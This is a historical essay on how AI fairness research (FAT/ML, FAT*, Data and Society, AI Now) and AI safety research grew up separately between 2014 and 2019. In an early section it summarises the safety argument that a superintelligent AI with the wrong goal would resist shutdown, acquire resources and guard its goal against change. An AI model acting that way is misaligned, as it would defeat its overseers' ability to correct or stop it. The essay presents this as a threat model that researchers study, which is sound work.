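# How AI Fairness Research and AI Safety Research Grew Up Separately, 2014–2019

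## The two communities and their position in early 2014

AI fairness research and AI safety research both study the harm that artificial intelligence can do. Fairness researchers study how automated decisions about loans, jobs, policing or advertising can disadvantage some groups of people. Safety researchers study how to keep AI systems beneficial and under human control, especially systems far more capable than any that existed when the field began. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) date the formal beginnings of both fields to the mid-2010s, when organisations were starting to use AI systems. Between 2014 and 2019 each field gained its own meetings and institutes, and the two developed largely separately.

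### Two concerns

A lender's scoring system illustrates what worried the fairness researchers. Such a system is typically built with machine learning, in which a program finds patterns that went with repayment in the records of past borrowers and applies them to new applicants, without anyone writing the rules by hand. Using these scores, the lender might reject people from one ethnic group far more often than equally reliable people from another, without anyone intending it. This can happen even if the lender has deleted ethnicity from the records, because postcodes or shopping habits may stand in for it. Algorithmic fairness is the study of how to define, measure and reduce such unequal treatment. Accountability is the further aim that whoever builds or uses the system must explain its decisions, answer for them and correct them. Outsiders who cannot see the program's workings can still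 audit it by giving it different names or other inputs and comparing the results.

The safety researchers started from a hypothetical machine that is extremely good at reaching goals and has the wrong goal. In their stock example, somebody tells a very powerful AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it does so at the expense of everything else, including people. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, gives the standard argument behind this example in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). He assumes that people can build a machine vastly better than humans at the skills that matter for taking over the world, and that they may do so before very long. He then relies on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so greater intelligence would not by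 itself make a machine stop pursuing paperclips. He also relies on the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain intermediate aims help with nearly every final goal, including staying switched on, gathering resources and keeping the final goal unchanged. Such a machine would therefore resist its owners' attempts to stop it, even without malice.

Three terms come from this argument. A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend.

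Critics have attacked the orthogonality thesis in particular. Häggström discusses an objection from Müller and Cannon, who argue that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out that killing people to make paperclips is wrong. He replies that they confuse facts with values, since a machine could know what humans think is wrong and not care. He also grants that the framework falls short of mathematical proof. In 2014 nobody could settle the matter by experiment, whereas fairness researchers could use a web browser to test a running system for unequal treatment.

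### What the participants called themselves

Writers in the 2020s usually describe "AI ethics" and "AI safety" as two camps. Häggström assigns bias, privacy, misinformation and energy use to ethics and existential risk to safety, and he calls the difference mostly one of emphasis. The names are unlikely to have marked settled camps in 2014, since an expert could still take them for near-synonyms in 2022. Häggström recalls that Scott Aaronson, a well-known computer scientist who took leave that year to work on safety at OpenAI, had done so until a few months before.

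People at the time used narrower names. Data miners who worked on unequal treatment spoke of "discrimination-aware data mining" or "fair knowledge discovery". Their vocabulary was still changing when *Algorithmic Bias* (Hajian, Bonchi and Castillo, 2016), a conference tutorial, used the subtitle "from discrimination discovery to fairness-aware data mining". People concerned with the safety of advanced AI usually spoke of "Friendly AI". "Fairness community" is a convenient name for the researchers, lawyers and social scientists who gathered from late 2014 around the FAT/ML (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning) workshops and the institutes close to them, though they never all accepted one label. "Safety community" is a similarly convenient name for the people around a handful of institutes concerned with advanced AI, and later around safety teams in companies.

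### Fairness research before 2014

Mathematical definitions of fairness predate machine learning researchers' interest in them by decades. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in employment and in publicly funded education, the psychologists who designed hiring and admission tests had to define what would make a test unfair. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, found that between 1966 and 1976 these psychologists formulated several of the criteria that machine learning researchers proposed again four decades later. Nancy Cole's 1973 criterion, for instance, requires that among people who would succeed, the test select the same share from every group. The psychologists also discovered that their criteria conflict with one another. They never agreed on which to prefer, and the work mostly stopped after 1976.

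Hutchinson and Mitchell date fairness research in machine learning from 2011, but data miners had begun somewhat earlier. In *Discrimination-aware data mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) examined the rules that software extracts from databases and that a bank might use to approve credit. They showed that removing sensitive attributes from the data does not guarantee a fair result, because a rule that looks harmless can still discriminate when combined with background knowledge. The classic case is redlining, in which American banks refused loans to whole neighbourhoods and so to the minorities who lived there. The researchers formally defined redlining and tested their method on a set of German credit records.

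Pedreschi then joined eleven other data miners and legal scholars, most of them at European universities, to propose a programme for the field in *Big data mining, fairness and privacy* (Pedreschi, Calders and colleagues, 2011). They distinguished two stages at which harm can occur. Extracting knowledge from personal data threatens privacy, and using that knowledge to make decisions about people can lead to discrimination. For example, a health service can plan prevention with a model that predicts a disease from hospital records, but an insurer can use the same model to screen applicants. The paper closed with ten research questions, several of which engineers could not answer alone: how an authority could check a claim that software is fair, what incentive a firm would have to buy fair software, and what remedy a citizen should have.

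The most influential definition of these years came from theoretical computer scientists, three of them in the research laboratories of Microsoft and IBM and two at the University of Toronto. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, which they presented at a conference in 2012, began from the principle that a system should treat similar people similarly. They supposed a measure *d*(*x*, *y*) of how different two people are for the task at hand, running from 0 to 1. The system *M* assigns each person a set of probabilities over the possible outcomes, and it counts as fair if, for every pair of people,

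*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*),

where *D* is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. If the measure puts two loan applicants 0.05 apart, and the only outcomes are approval and refusal, then their chances of approval may differ by at most five percentage points. A lender could meet this condition by giving everybody the same odds, which would be useless to it. So the researchers added a second step: among all the systems that satisfy the condition, find the one that costs the lender least, a problem that a computer can solve efficiently.

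Dwork and colleagues also considered a simpler requirement, which they called statistical parity, that the people who receive a given decision mirror the population. They thought it insufficient, since a firm could accept the right share of a minority and deliberately choose the "wrong" members of it. Their own definition left a gap, which they acknowledged, because somebody had to supply the measure of similarity. They imagined that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it. The mathematics therefore did not settle the most disputed question, who counts as similar to whom, so a field that built on this work would need lawyers and social scientists.

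Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, gave fairness researchers something they had lacked, a measured case that the public could understand. A Google search for her own name had produced an ad hinting at an arrest record, but she could find no such record. To see whether this was a pattern, she took 63 first names that earlier studies or her own observations linked to black or white Americans, collected the full names of real people with those first names, and searched for 2,184 of the full names on two websites. Names such as DeShawn, Darnell and Jermaine drew ads suggesting an arrest in 81 to 86 per cent of searches on one site and 92 to 95 per cent on the other. For names such as Geoffrey, Jill and Emma, the figures were 23 to 29 per cent and 0 to 60 per cent.

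Those are the most extreme figures, and they apply to particular names. On the site that carried more of the ads, a black-identifying name was 25 per cent more likely to draw a suggestion of arrest, a smaller but still statistically significant gap. There were exceptions, such as Dustin, a mostly white name that drew such ads 81 and 100 per cent of the time. Sweeney could not establish the cause. The advertiser maintained that it had given Google the same text for groups of surnames, without regard to first names, so it was unclear how much of the pattern came from Google's software and how much from prejudice in society. She also reviewed American law and found little in it that would help someone whose name attracted such an ad.

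Legal scholars and internet researchers were meanwhile criticising big data, the practice of collecting and mining very large sets of records. In 2012, danah boyd and Kate Crawford, who later helped found the field's two independent institutes, argued that such records reflect the judgements of the people who collect, clean and interpret them. This work used little mathematics but dealt with the same systems.

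### Safety research before 2014

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the oldest safety organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now MIRI), in 2000. According to MIRI's own history, they wanted to accelerate progress towards AI smarter than humans. The concern with controlling such an AI came later. For most of its first dozen years, the institute sought supporters as much as research results. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records annual Singularity Summits from 2006 to 2012, which attracted researchers and the general public, and describes two websites, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, as centres of discussion about rationality and existential risk. LessWrong, a forum with a devoted readership, grew up around Yudkowsky's long series of essays on how to reason well.

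In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), its director, Luke Muehlhauser, told supporters that the community was now large enough to "pivot to research". The institute had by then published more than thirty papers. It also sold the Summits to Singularity University, a separate organisation, and agreed to change its own name to prevent confusion. In January it announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2013). MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013) explained an advantage of the deliberately bland name: researchers had told the institute that they could feel awkward working under one that sounded too narrow. Its leaders evidently knew that their standing among academics was a problem.

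The research itself was very small in scale. MIRI's first workshop, a week in November 2012 on logic, probability and reflection, had four participants: Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and two people from Google (MIRI, 2013). They studied the mathematics of reasoning, which had little direct connection to any software then in use.

Two other organisations worked on related questions in the more conventional setting of a university. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects, with AI as one danger among several. In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who had helped to create Skype, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. By early 2014 the safety researchers therefore had three organisations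 but few papers in mainstream computer science, while the fairness researchers had published in established computer science venues but had almost no institutions of their own.

### January 2014

Both groups found a larger audience at about the same time, partly because of deep learning, the branch of machine learning that trains networks of many layers of simple units. In 2012 a Toronto team used it to win the main image recognition contest by a wide margin. At the end of 2013 DeepMind, a small London company, reported a program that had learned to play several Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. Deep learning mattered to the fairness researchers as well, because they were worried about personal data in bulk. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*, Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics, called the technique "very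 useful in mining so called 'big data'".

Google confirmed on 27 January 2014 that it was buying DeepMind. The AFP report *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) gives a rumoured price of $400 million to $500 million, while Efrati (2014), in The Information's *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, put it above $500 million. The sale mattered to the safety researchers because one of their own, Tallinn, had been close to the company. DeepMind's *Unaudited Abbreviated Accounts* (2014) list him as a director until 24 January. Citing two people familiar with the deal, Efrati also reported that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board to ensure that nobody abused the technology. One machine learning researcher told a reporter that the field was a very long way from having to worry about the ethics of AI. A Harvard-hosted blog post, *Google DeepMind society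 too must ask more ethical questions* (2014), argued instead that the public ought to take up such questions and not leave them to Google.

A government review prompted by privacy concerns gave fairness researchers their opening. On 17 January, in a speech about the National Security Agency's surveillance programmes, President Obama asked his counsellor John Podesta to review within 90 days how big data was affecting American life. Sullivan (2014), in *White House says big data could be used to discriminate against Americans*, reported that discrimination emerged as an unexpected concern in the review group's meetings. Civil rights leaders said employers might mark down applicants for living too far from the job. They could not point to specific cases, which suggests that measured cases like Sweeney's were still rare.

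The finding nonetheless went into the final report, the Executive Office of the President's *Big Data*, published on 1 May 2014. In it, Podesta's group warned that companies could "digitally redline" unwanted customers, tenants or employees. They had some evidence of unintended harm. A 2009 evaluation had found that E-Verify, a federal database that employers use to check whether new staff may work in the United States, at first wrongly failed to confirm 0.3 per cent of citizens and 2.1 per cent of non-citizens. Before launching a smartphone app for reporting potholes, Boston's engineers had realised that it would steer repairs towards wealthier streets, so they gave it to the city's road inspectors first.

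The review also brought some of the future fairness community into contact with officials. Three university conferences fed into it, and *EEOC's Next Step* (2014), a blog post on employment law, names the hosts of the one on "social, cultural and ethical dimensions" as New York University's Information Law Institute and Data and Society, the research institute that boyd had just set up in New York. So within a fortnight in January a large company had taken notice of one set of concerns and the White House had opened the door to the other. The main organisations and meetings of the following years began in this order:

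| Date | What began | Where it belonged |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Data and Society, New York | Fairness |
| March 2014 | Future of Life Institute (FLI), Boston area | Safety |
| December 2014 | FAT/ML workshops, Montreal | Fairness |
| December 2015 | OpenAI, San Francisco | AI company, with safety among its stated aims |
| July 2016 | AI Now, as a symposium in New York | Fairness |
| August 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Berkeley | Safety |
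| September 2016 | Partnership on AI | Joint body of large technology companies |
| October 2016 | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), Cambridge | Safety, with a wider remit |
| November 2017 | AI Now Institute, New York University | Fairness |
| February 2018 | FAT* conference, New York (FAccT from 2020) | Fairness |

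## The fairness workshops and the FAT* conference

The White House's big data report of May 2014 recommended that the government acquire more "technical expertise to stop discrimination". On 12 December 2014, Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt held a one-day workshop in Montreal at NIPS (now NeurIPS), the large annual machine learning conference. Hardt had co-written *Fairness Through Awareness*, and Barocas had helped to organise a conference on governing algorithms at New York University the year before. In their announcement on the NeurIPS website, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, they quoted the recommendation and wrote, "Our workshop takes up this call." They presented discrimination both as a constraint on what engineers may build and as a source of new computational problems. They asked whether a program could sort people accurately without discriminating,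 whether anyone could test an existing program for compliance with a policy, and whether a program would stay accurate once the public knew which signals it relied on.

### From Montreal to Stockholm

The fullest account of the day is *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a post by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil on her blog, mathbabe. O'Neil had left a job at Intent Media in 2011 to study these questions, and as far as she knew, nobody else was working on them then. European data miners had been publishing on discrimination since 2008, which suggests that early groups in the field knew little of one another. In Montreal she found lawyers, computer scientists and policy people in one room.

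O'Neil arrived during the talk by Hanna Wallach, a machine learning researcher at Microsoft who had moved into computational social science. Wallach wanted social scientists to work with machine learning specialists. She also warned, according to Microsoft Research's *Addressing Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, that a pattern that holds on average across a large dataset may not hold for smaller groups within it. O'Neil liked the proposed partnership but doubted it would spread, because she saw no sign of social scientists working in finance.

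Michael Tschantz then presented an audit of Google's advertising that he had done with Anupam Datta. They set up browsers with no history, treated each one as an invented user, and compared the ads these users received. The invented men saw far more ads connected with jobs paying over $200,000 than the invented women, who had made the same searches. The ads were for career coaching, and the advertisers might have judged that men would pay more for it. Like Sweeney's study of arrest ads, the experiment showed that the two groups were treated differently, but not who had caused this. O'Neil added that Google changes its software constantly, so the same experiment might give a different result an hour later.

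Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian had worked out a precise mathematical test of whether data still carries traces of race through postcodes and other stand-ins. To remove these traces, they proposed ranking people within their own group and letting the model use only that rank. O'Neil gave the example of a mathematics department that wants women to make up 40 per cent of its graduate students, so it ranks the men and the women separately and takes the top of each list. She said this was essentially affirmative action, which she favoured.

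Ed Felten and Josh Kroll addressed accountability, proposing an encrypted trail of records that an organisation could use to prove it had applied the same algorithm to everybody. Their method would show whether a court had applied its rules consistently to all defendants, but not whether the rules themselves were fair. David Robinson and Harlan Yu, who had worked with civil rights groups and on the White House review, spoke about persuading officials. In the discussion after their talk, participants came to agree that legislators respond to stories about wronged individuals, and that the researchers needed to collect some.

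The series then moved from host to host. In 2015 it met on 11 July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Lille, France. The organisers' call for papers, reposted by the Slovenian blog Podatkovje as *cfp. Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (2015), invited theoretical models, empirical work "and everything in between". ICML's (2015) schedule lists a closing panel of Friedler, Wallach, Fernando Diaz and Mykola Pechenizkiy, chaired by Venkatasubramanian, so several of the Montreal speakers were already becoming regulars.

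The third workshop was held in New York in 2016 alongside two meetings on data transparency, rather than at a machine learning conference, as the organisers explained in their *Call for Papers*. The schedule on the blog Nuit Blanche lists at least 23 papers. Two of them, one by Alexandra Chouldechova and one by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, were about why a risk score cannot generally satisfy several attractive definitions of fairness at once. Carmelyn Malalis, head of New York City's human rights commission, gave a talk on enforcing the law "in an era of algorithms", and the day closed with a panel on how to build a community and set its agenda.

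In August 2017 the workshop was held in Halifax, Canada, where KDD, the main data mining conference, also met that month. The fifth and last workshop, in Stockholm in July 2018, was again at ICML and had grown to two days. In their call for papers, the organisers still promised work that would be "computationally rigorous and scientifically defensible" (FAT/ML, 2018), but their list of topics now included doubts about that approach. They asked who should decide what is fair when fairness becomes a goal for a machine learning system, and whether there were dangers in turning such questions into computational problems at all.

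### A conference of its own

By the time of the Stockholm workshop, the community had already held its first independent conference, FAT* 2018. A workshop inside a machine learning conference draws mainly on that conference's attendees, so in 2014 Barocas and Hardt had asked for new thinking "within machine learning itself". The FAT* organisers solicited papers from statistics, the humanities and law as well as computer science. They explained in the press release that they wanted to bring technical researchers together with scholars of society, public policy and law. They also wanted a place to publish peer-reviewed work. Barocas, the general chair, said there was already "a vibrant and diverse community uniquely committed to practical responses" to the problems of computing.

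The asterisk in FAT*, pronounced "fat star", reflects how far the subject had spread. By then there were workshops on recommender systems (FAT/REC), ethics in language processing and transparency in data, as well as FAT/ML. Programmers use an asterisk as a wildcard for any string of characters, so the natural reading of the name is fairness, accountability and transparency in any kind of system, with or without machine learning.

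The conference took place on 23 and 24 February 2018 at New York University's law school. The organisers expected more than 450 people. The programme had six tutorials and 17 papers chosen by a committee of 46. The funders were the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, the MacArthur Foundation, Google, Facebook Research and the software company H2O.ai. Members of the fairness community had previously audited Google's ads.

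The committee gave two prizes for best paper. Aditya Menon and Robert Williamson won one for a purely technical paper, in which they measured how much accuracy a yes-or-no classifier must give up to become fairer and provided an algorithm for balancing the two. Chouldechova and three colleagues won the other for a case study of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child protection staff used a risk score to help decide which calls to a maltreatment hotline to investigate. Friedler, who co-chaired the programme committee, said the organisers hoped to encourage work that combined statistics and social context as this second paper did.

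Latanya Sweeney opened the conference with a lecture called "Saving Humanity", in which, according to the programme published by ACM FAccT, she asked whether humanity was at risk. A safety researcher might have asked the same question, but Sweeney was concerned about people with unaccountable power rather than a machine with the wrong goal. She argued that unelected technology designers now make policy through the products they build, and that what those products allow can redefine every law and historical protection.

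In January 2019 the conference moved to Atlanta and joined the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists. Its general chairs were Jamie Morgenstern, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, and danah boyd of Microsoft Research and Data and Society. The programme now listed 41 papers. Hongsup Shin, an attendee who published notes on each meeting, recalls that many speakers in New York had presented examples of biased systems or discussed how to define fairness, whereas in Atlanta more of them used mathematical models to follow the effects of bias over time (Shin 2019). Few government officials came because of the long federal shutdown that winter, and Shin missed the link to policy.

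The organisers of the January 2020 meeting in Barcelona tried to correct the balance between disciplines. Shin (2020), in *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020*, reports that they created separate tracks for law and for social science and humanities alongside the computer science track. They also introduced sessions called CRAFT ("Critiquing and Rethinking Accountability, Fairness and Transparency") to bring in activists, lawyers and others who do not usually write conference papers. One session dealt with when researchers and engineers should refuse to design, build or deploy a system. Another concerned disabled people, whose conditions vary so much that there may be no practical amount of training data that represents them well. Many also prefer not to disclose a disability to an auditor. The conference changed its name to FAccT immediately after the meeting.

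### Working across disciplines

The organisers had to help computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists understand one another. One of the unusual features they added to the programme for this purpose was the discussant, a second speaker who responds to a lecture. In 2018 Jason Schultz of New York University's law school responded to Sweeney, a computer scientist, and Cynthia Dwork, who had led the work on *Fairness Through Awareness*, responded to Deborah Hellman, a legal philosopher who spoke on when discrimination is wrong and why.

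FAT* also held translation tutorials. Some explained technical ideas to social scientists, as Arvind Narayanan did in "21 Fairness Definitions and Their Politics". Others were for computer scientists. In one, Elizabeth Bender, a lawyer with the Legal Aid Society in New York, joined the statistician Kristian Lum and an entrepreneur, Terrence Wilkerson, to explain pretrial detention and its consequences. Researchers designing fair bail scores could learn there how bail worked from someone who represented defendants.

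Civil rights organisations and people with first-hand experience had a larger role in Atlanta. The programme published by ACM FAccT includes an invited tutorial by the Southern Poverty Law Center on hate groups and a session in which Glenn Rodriguez, with Cynthia Conti-Cook, described fighting a risk score after a parole board turned him down. The organisers also held a town hall. By 2020 they were giving attendees explicit rules for conversation, including a request in ACM FAT*'s *2020 program* (2020) not to imply that there are things everybody ought to know.

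The disciplines were polite to one another, but they did not have equal weight. ACM FAccT's list of committees for 2019 shows eight reviewing tracks, only one of which was for law, policy and critical analysis. Most of the others were branches of computer science and statistics. Talks in Barcelona lasted eight minutes, and Shin found that some computer scientists filled theirs with equations that much of the audience could not have followed.

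### Formal definitions and their critics

The community disagreed most sharply over how much mathematics could contribute to fairness. The disagreement became public in Atlanta, in a session named "Framing and Abstraction", and the critics were insiders. Friedler and Venkatasubramanian co-wrote *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd et al., 2019), and one of its examples of the field's habits was their own paper on repairing training data.

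Selbst and colleagues criticized abstraction, the practice of describing a system only by its inputs and outputs and ignoring whatever surrounds it. Computer scientists learn to do this early in their training. Selbst and colleagues argued that it misleads them when they work on fairness, because fairness is a property of institutions such as courts and employers, not of the software they use. They called for a sociotechnical view, which treats the software and the people who use it as one system.

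Bail shows what they meant. Suppose a risk score recommends detention for 30 in every 100 defendants from each of two ethnic groups, and its makers guarantee that the groups fare equally. Judges see the score but decide for themselves. If they detain ten more people from one group, against the score's advice, the result is 30 detained from one group and 40 from the other. The guarantee remains true of the recommendations and is false of the people in jail. Selbst and colleagues called this error the framing trap, and they identified four others:

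- **Portability.** Programmers prize code that they can reuse, but a definition of fairness that suits hiring may be wrong for bail, and one that suits one court may not suit the next.
- **Formalism.** No formula captures the whole meaning of fairness. Firing someone because of her race is illegal and firing her for another reason may be legal, although the outcome is identical, so the law looks at the procedure as well as the result. What counts as wrongful discrimination also depends on the society, and citizens have a right to go on arguing about it.
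- **Ripple effects.** A new tool changes the behaviour of the people around it. A score that predicts reoffending may lead judges to concentrate on keeping dangerous people locked up and to neglect the other purposes of punishment, such as rehabilitation, which nobody has put into numbers.
- **Solutionism.** Researchers who begin with the technology never get to ask whether anyone should build it.

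As a remedy, they suggested that designers model at least one social element, such as the judge's likely response. They admitted that nobody could model everything, and that trying to would lose the benefits of abstraction.

The main reply is that formal work exposes hidden choices. The standard example is COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica objected that its error rates differed between black and white defendants, and its makers answered that it was equally accurate for both. Chouldechova, and Kleinberg and his colleagues, showed that these two standards generally conflict. Because of that result, neither side can present its own standard as the obvious one, and anyone who adopts such a score has to decide which kind of error matters more and defend that decision. Menon and Williamson did something similar in their prize-winning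 paper, which quantified how much accuracy is lost for each degree of fairness.

Formal work can also produce arguments for reform. Kleinberg's lecture in Atlanta presented a model of the Rooney Rule, under which an employer must include at least one candidate from an under-represented group among the finalists. The model depends on only three quantities: the make-up of the candidate pool, the strength of the recruiters' bias and how common outstanding candidates are. Shin reports that, under certain conditions, the rule leaves the biased employer better off by its own standards. A year later in Barcelona, Rediet Abebe and colleagues argued more generally that computational research can play valuable roles in addressing social problems.

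Selbst and colleagues accepted part of this reply. They wrote that avoiding the formalism trap need not mean rejecting mathematics, and they used the proofs that definitions of fairness conflict to conclude that the social context has to settle the choice between them. The two sides therefore disagreed less than the tone of the argument suggests. The reply works well against the complaint that formulas hide values, since a formula is easier to inspect than a judge's intuition. It is weaker against the charge of solutionism, because a precise comparison of ten bail scores helps a county choose among them but not decide whether to use a score at all.

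### What the community studied, and who it was

In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) tried to measure the balance between these approaches. They collected all 224 papers from the 2018 to 2021 conferences and labelled each by hand by topic and method, using more than one label where necessary. They checked the result with software that finds groups of words that often occur together, and with a map of which papers cite which. They also sent a questionnaire to people who had written, reviewed or organised for the conference.

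Fairness was a topic in 69 per cent of the papers, and transparency and accountability were each a topic in 26 per cent. Most papers on fairness compared outcomes between social groups and few dealt with fair procedure, which supports one of Selbst and colleagues' complaints. The papers on accountability mostly proposed technical auditing tools or industry standards and contributed little on regulation. About 61 per cent of all papers were broadly scientific or technical and 30 per cent belonged to the humanities, social sciences or arts, although the share from law, social science and ethics grew over the four years. Only 23 papers used original empirical data. Many of the others reused the same few public datasets, including COMPAS and a set of German credit records.

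Laufer and colleagues added a fourth label, "long-term impact", after reading a sample of the papers, and it applied to 17 per cent of them. The most common subject under that label was trust and disinformation, whereas a safety researcher would have expected superintelligence.

The questionnaire is much weaker evidence. Of the 918 people the researchers approached, 60 replied, or 6.5 per cent. Of the 54 who described their politics, 67 per cent chose "liberal", nobody chose "conservative" or "libertarian", and the rest used their own words, most often "socialist". People with strong feelings about the conference were presumably the most likely to answer, and the mailing list left out ordinary attendees and people whose papers had been rejected. The researchers disclosed that all five of them lean left and that they began the study convinced that the conference needed a wider range of politics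 and topics. Answers from 54 volunteers can't establish that the community had no conservatives, but it is hard to doubt that it leaned well to the left.

The written answers are a better guide to what people were arguing about. Respondents described a divide between technical researchers, social scientists and activists, which one of them saw as a split between those who count incremental progress as progress and those who accept only revolution. One had heard colleagues speak of engineers with open disdain. Another wanted to limit corporate researchers' role in organising the conference. These answers date from after 2019, when relations with the technology companies had worsened, so they may exaggerate how divided the earlier meetings were.

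When Laufer and colleagues asked which further values the conference should take up, the 36 people who answered named about nineteen, including "safety". It is unclear what the word meant to whoever proposed it. One respondent worried that having a separate conference might isolate the people who cared about values from the main body of computer scientists.

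## Data and Society and the AI Now Institute

The FAT/ML workshops and the FAT* conference lasted a day or two each year, and most of their papers were technical. Two research centres in New York, Data and Society and the AI Now Institute, gave social scientists, lawyers and activists a place to work on the same problems all year round. Both stood outside computer science departments and technology companies. AI Now's founders later explained this choice in *AI Now Report 2018*, where Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues (2018) argued that work on the social effects of AI could not stay solely inside computer science and engineering departments, because these do not train people to research the social world. They also did not trust companies to supervise themselves, since most had no internal system for holding anyone accountable for an AI system. However, the separation from companies was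 incomplete from the start, because the founders of both centres also held posts at Microsoft or Google.

### Data and Society

danah boyd had trained in computer science before she became known for her research on teenagers and social media, and she had worked at Microsoft Research since 2009. She founded the institute in 2013 with a gift from Microsoft, according to Data and Society's *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance*. That December it advertised for its first fellows in a notice that survives in the UNC Center for Media Law and Policy's *Data and Society Research Institute* (2013), and called itself a "think/do tank". InfluenceWatch's *Data & Society* dates the founding to 2014, which is when the public first saw much of it. In March of that year the institute co-hosted a conference for the White House's big data review, and in the summer the fellows arrived.

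Foundations soon added to Microsoft's funding. Inside Philanthropy's *A New Think Tank on Data and Society* names Gates, Omidyar and Ford among the early backers and describes two grants from the MacArthur Foundation. One, for $875,000, paid for research on how government policy and technology affect new ways of learning. The other provided $400,000 over two years for Intelligence and Autonomy, a programme on software that makes decisions in place of people.

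The institute brought professions together mainly through its fellowship programme. Fellows spent part of their time in Manhattan and worked on their own projects. The website Responsible Data reports that the institute would accept anything from a white paper to a piece of technology. Data and Society (2014) announced twelve fellows in its first class, including a librarian who wanted to help libraries protect their users' privacy, an artist who made maps, and a news editor who planned to explain data issues through fiction. Others worked on subjects familiar to FAT/ML participants. Martha Poon studied how credit scoring affects people's access to loans, and Seeta Peña Gangadharan compared ways of detecting data-driven discrimination against marginalised groups.

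Karen Levy, a sociologist with a law degree, examined how digital monitoring changes the way people think about accountability, discretion and trust. According to Data and Society's *Press & Announcements*, the New York Times reported in March 2015 that she had completed a three-year study of performance tracking in the trucking industry. She must have begun the study before she became a fellow, so the institute did more to support and publicise it than to originate it.

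Tim Hwang, a partner in a law and technology firm, had the project closest to AI safety research. He set out to develop general principles for policy on "intelligent systems" in finance, medicine, transport and warfare. This was apparently the project that MacArthur funded as Intelligence and Autonomy. Inside Philanthropy describes the problem as the lack of a coherent policy framework to protect the public interest. Safety researchers would also have worried about delegating this kind of work to machines, but mainly to far more capable ones.

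### Data and civil rights

On 30 October 2014, six weeks before the first FAT/ML workshop, Data and Society held a conference on data and civil rights at the Newseum in Washington. Its co-hosts were the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of American rights groups, and New America's Open Technology Institute. The organisers built on *Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data*, a statement issued that spring by civil rights groups including the NAACP and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The blog post *Civil rights and big data* (2014) lists the statement's five demands: an end to high-tech profiling, fairness in automated decisions, respect for constitutional principles, more individual control over personal information, and protection from inaccurate data. To meet the last demand, companies and governments would have to disclose the data behind important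 decisions and let people correct it.

For the conference, the hosts wrote primers on criminal justice, education, employment, finance, health and housing, and one on the technology. Data and Society's *Data & Fairness* explains that they took a long-standing civil rights problem and asked how data might change it. The criminal justice primer, *Data & Civil Rights* (Rosenblat, Wikelius and colleagues, 2014), began with prisons. The United States had 2.2 million people behind bars, and communities of colour made up 30 per cent of the population but 60 per cent of the prisoners. A technical paper on fairness would more often begin with a dataset or a formula and look for an application afterwards.

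The institute used the same approach for its primer on police body cameras, published in February 2015. After a police officer shot Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in August 2014, many people called for officers to be required to wear cameras, and police forces and civil rights advocates had high hopes for them. The institute found no conclusive evidence that cameras would reduce the deaths of black men in encounters with the police. Small pilot studies had found milder benefits: officers and civilians were more polite when both knew a camera was running, and people made fewer fraudulent complaints. The existing research was thin, so the review could not show that cameras fail to save lives. The primer was useful in practice because it identified decisions each police force had to make, such as when an officer must record, how long to keep the footage and who may see it. Two forces with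 identical cameras could differ greatly in accountability depending on these decisions.

### From symposium to institute

AI Now began as a symposium on the near-term effects of AI, which Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research and Meredith Whittaker of Google chaired with the White House in July 2016. They held the second symposium without the White House, at the MIT Media Lab on 10 July 2017. In their opening talk (*AI Now 2017 Symposium*), Crawford and Whittaker (2017) said that the White House science office was no longer actively engaged in AI policy under President Trump. They then announced the AI Now Initiative, a research institute to be based in New York.

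Crawford and Whittaker argued that AI was spreading through everyday life while people knew little about its effects, and that studying those effects would take methods from many disciplines. One of their examples was a RAND Corporation study of Chicago's predictive policing system, which gave officers a "heat list" of people to watch. In their summary of the findings, the system did not reduce violent crime but led to more harassment and arrests of the people on the list. The police kept using it. An engineer who checked only how accurately the software ranked people could have missed its effects on crime and on the people listed.

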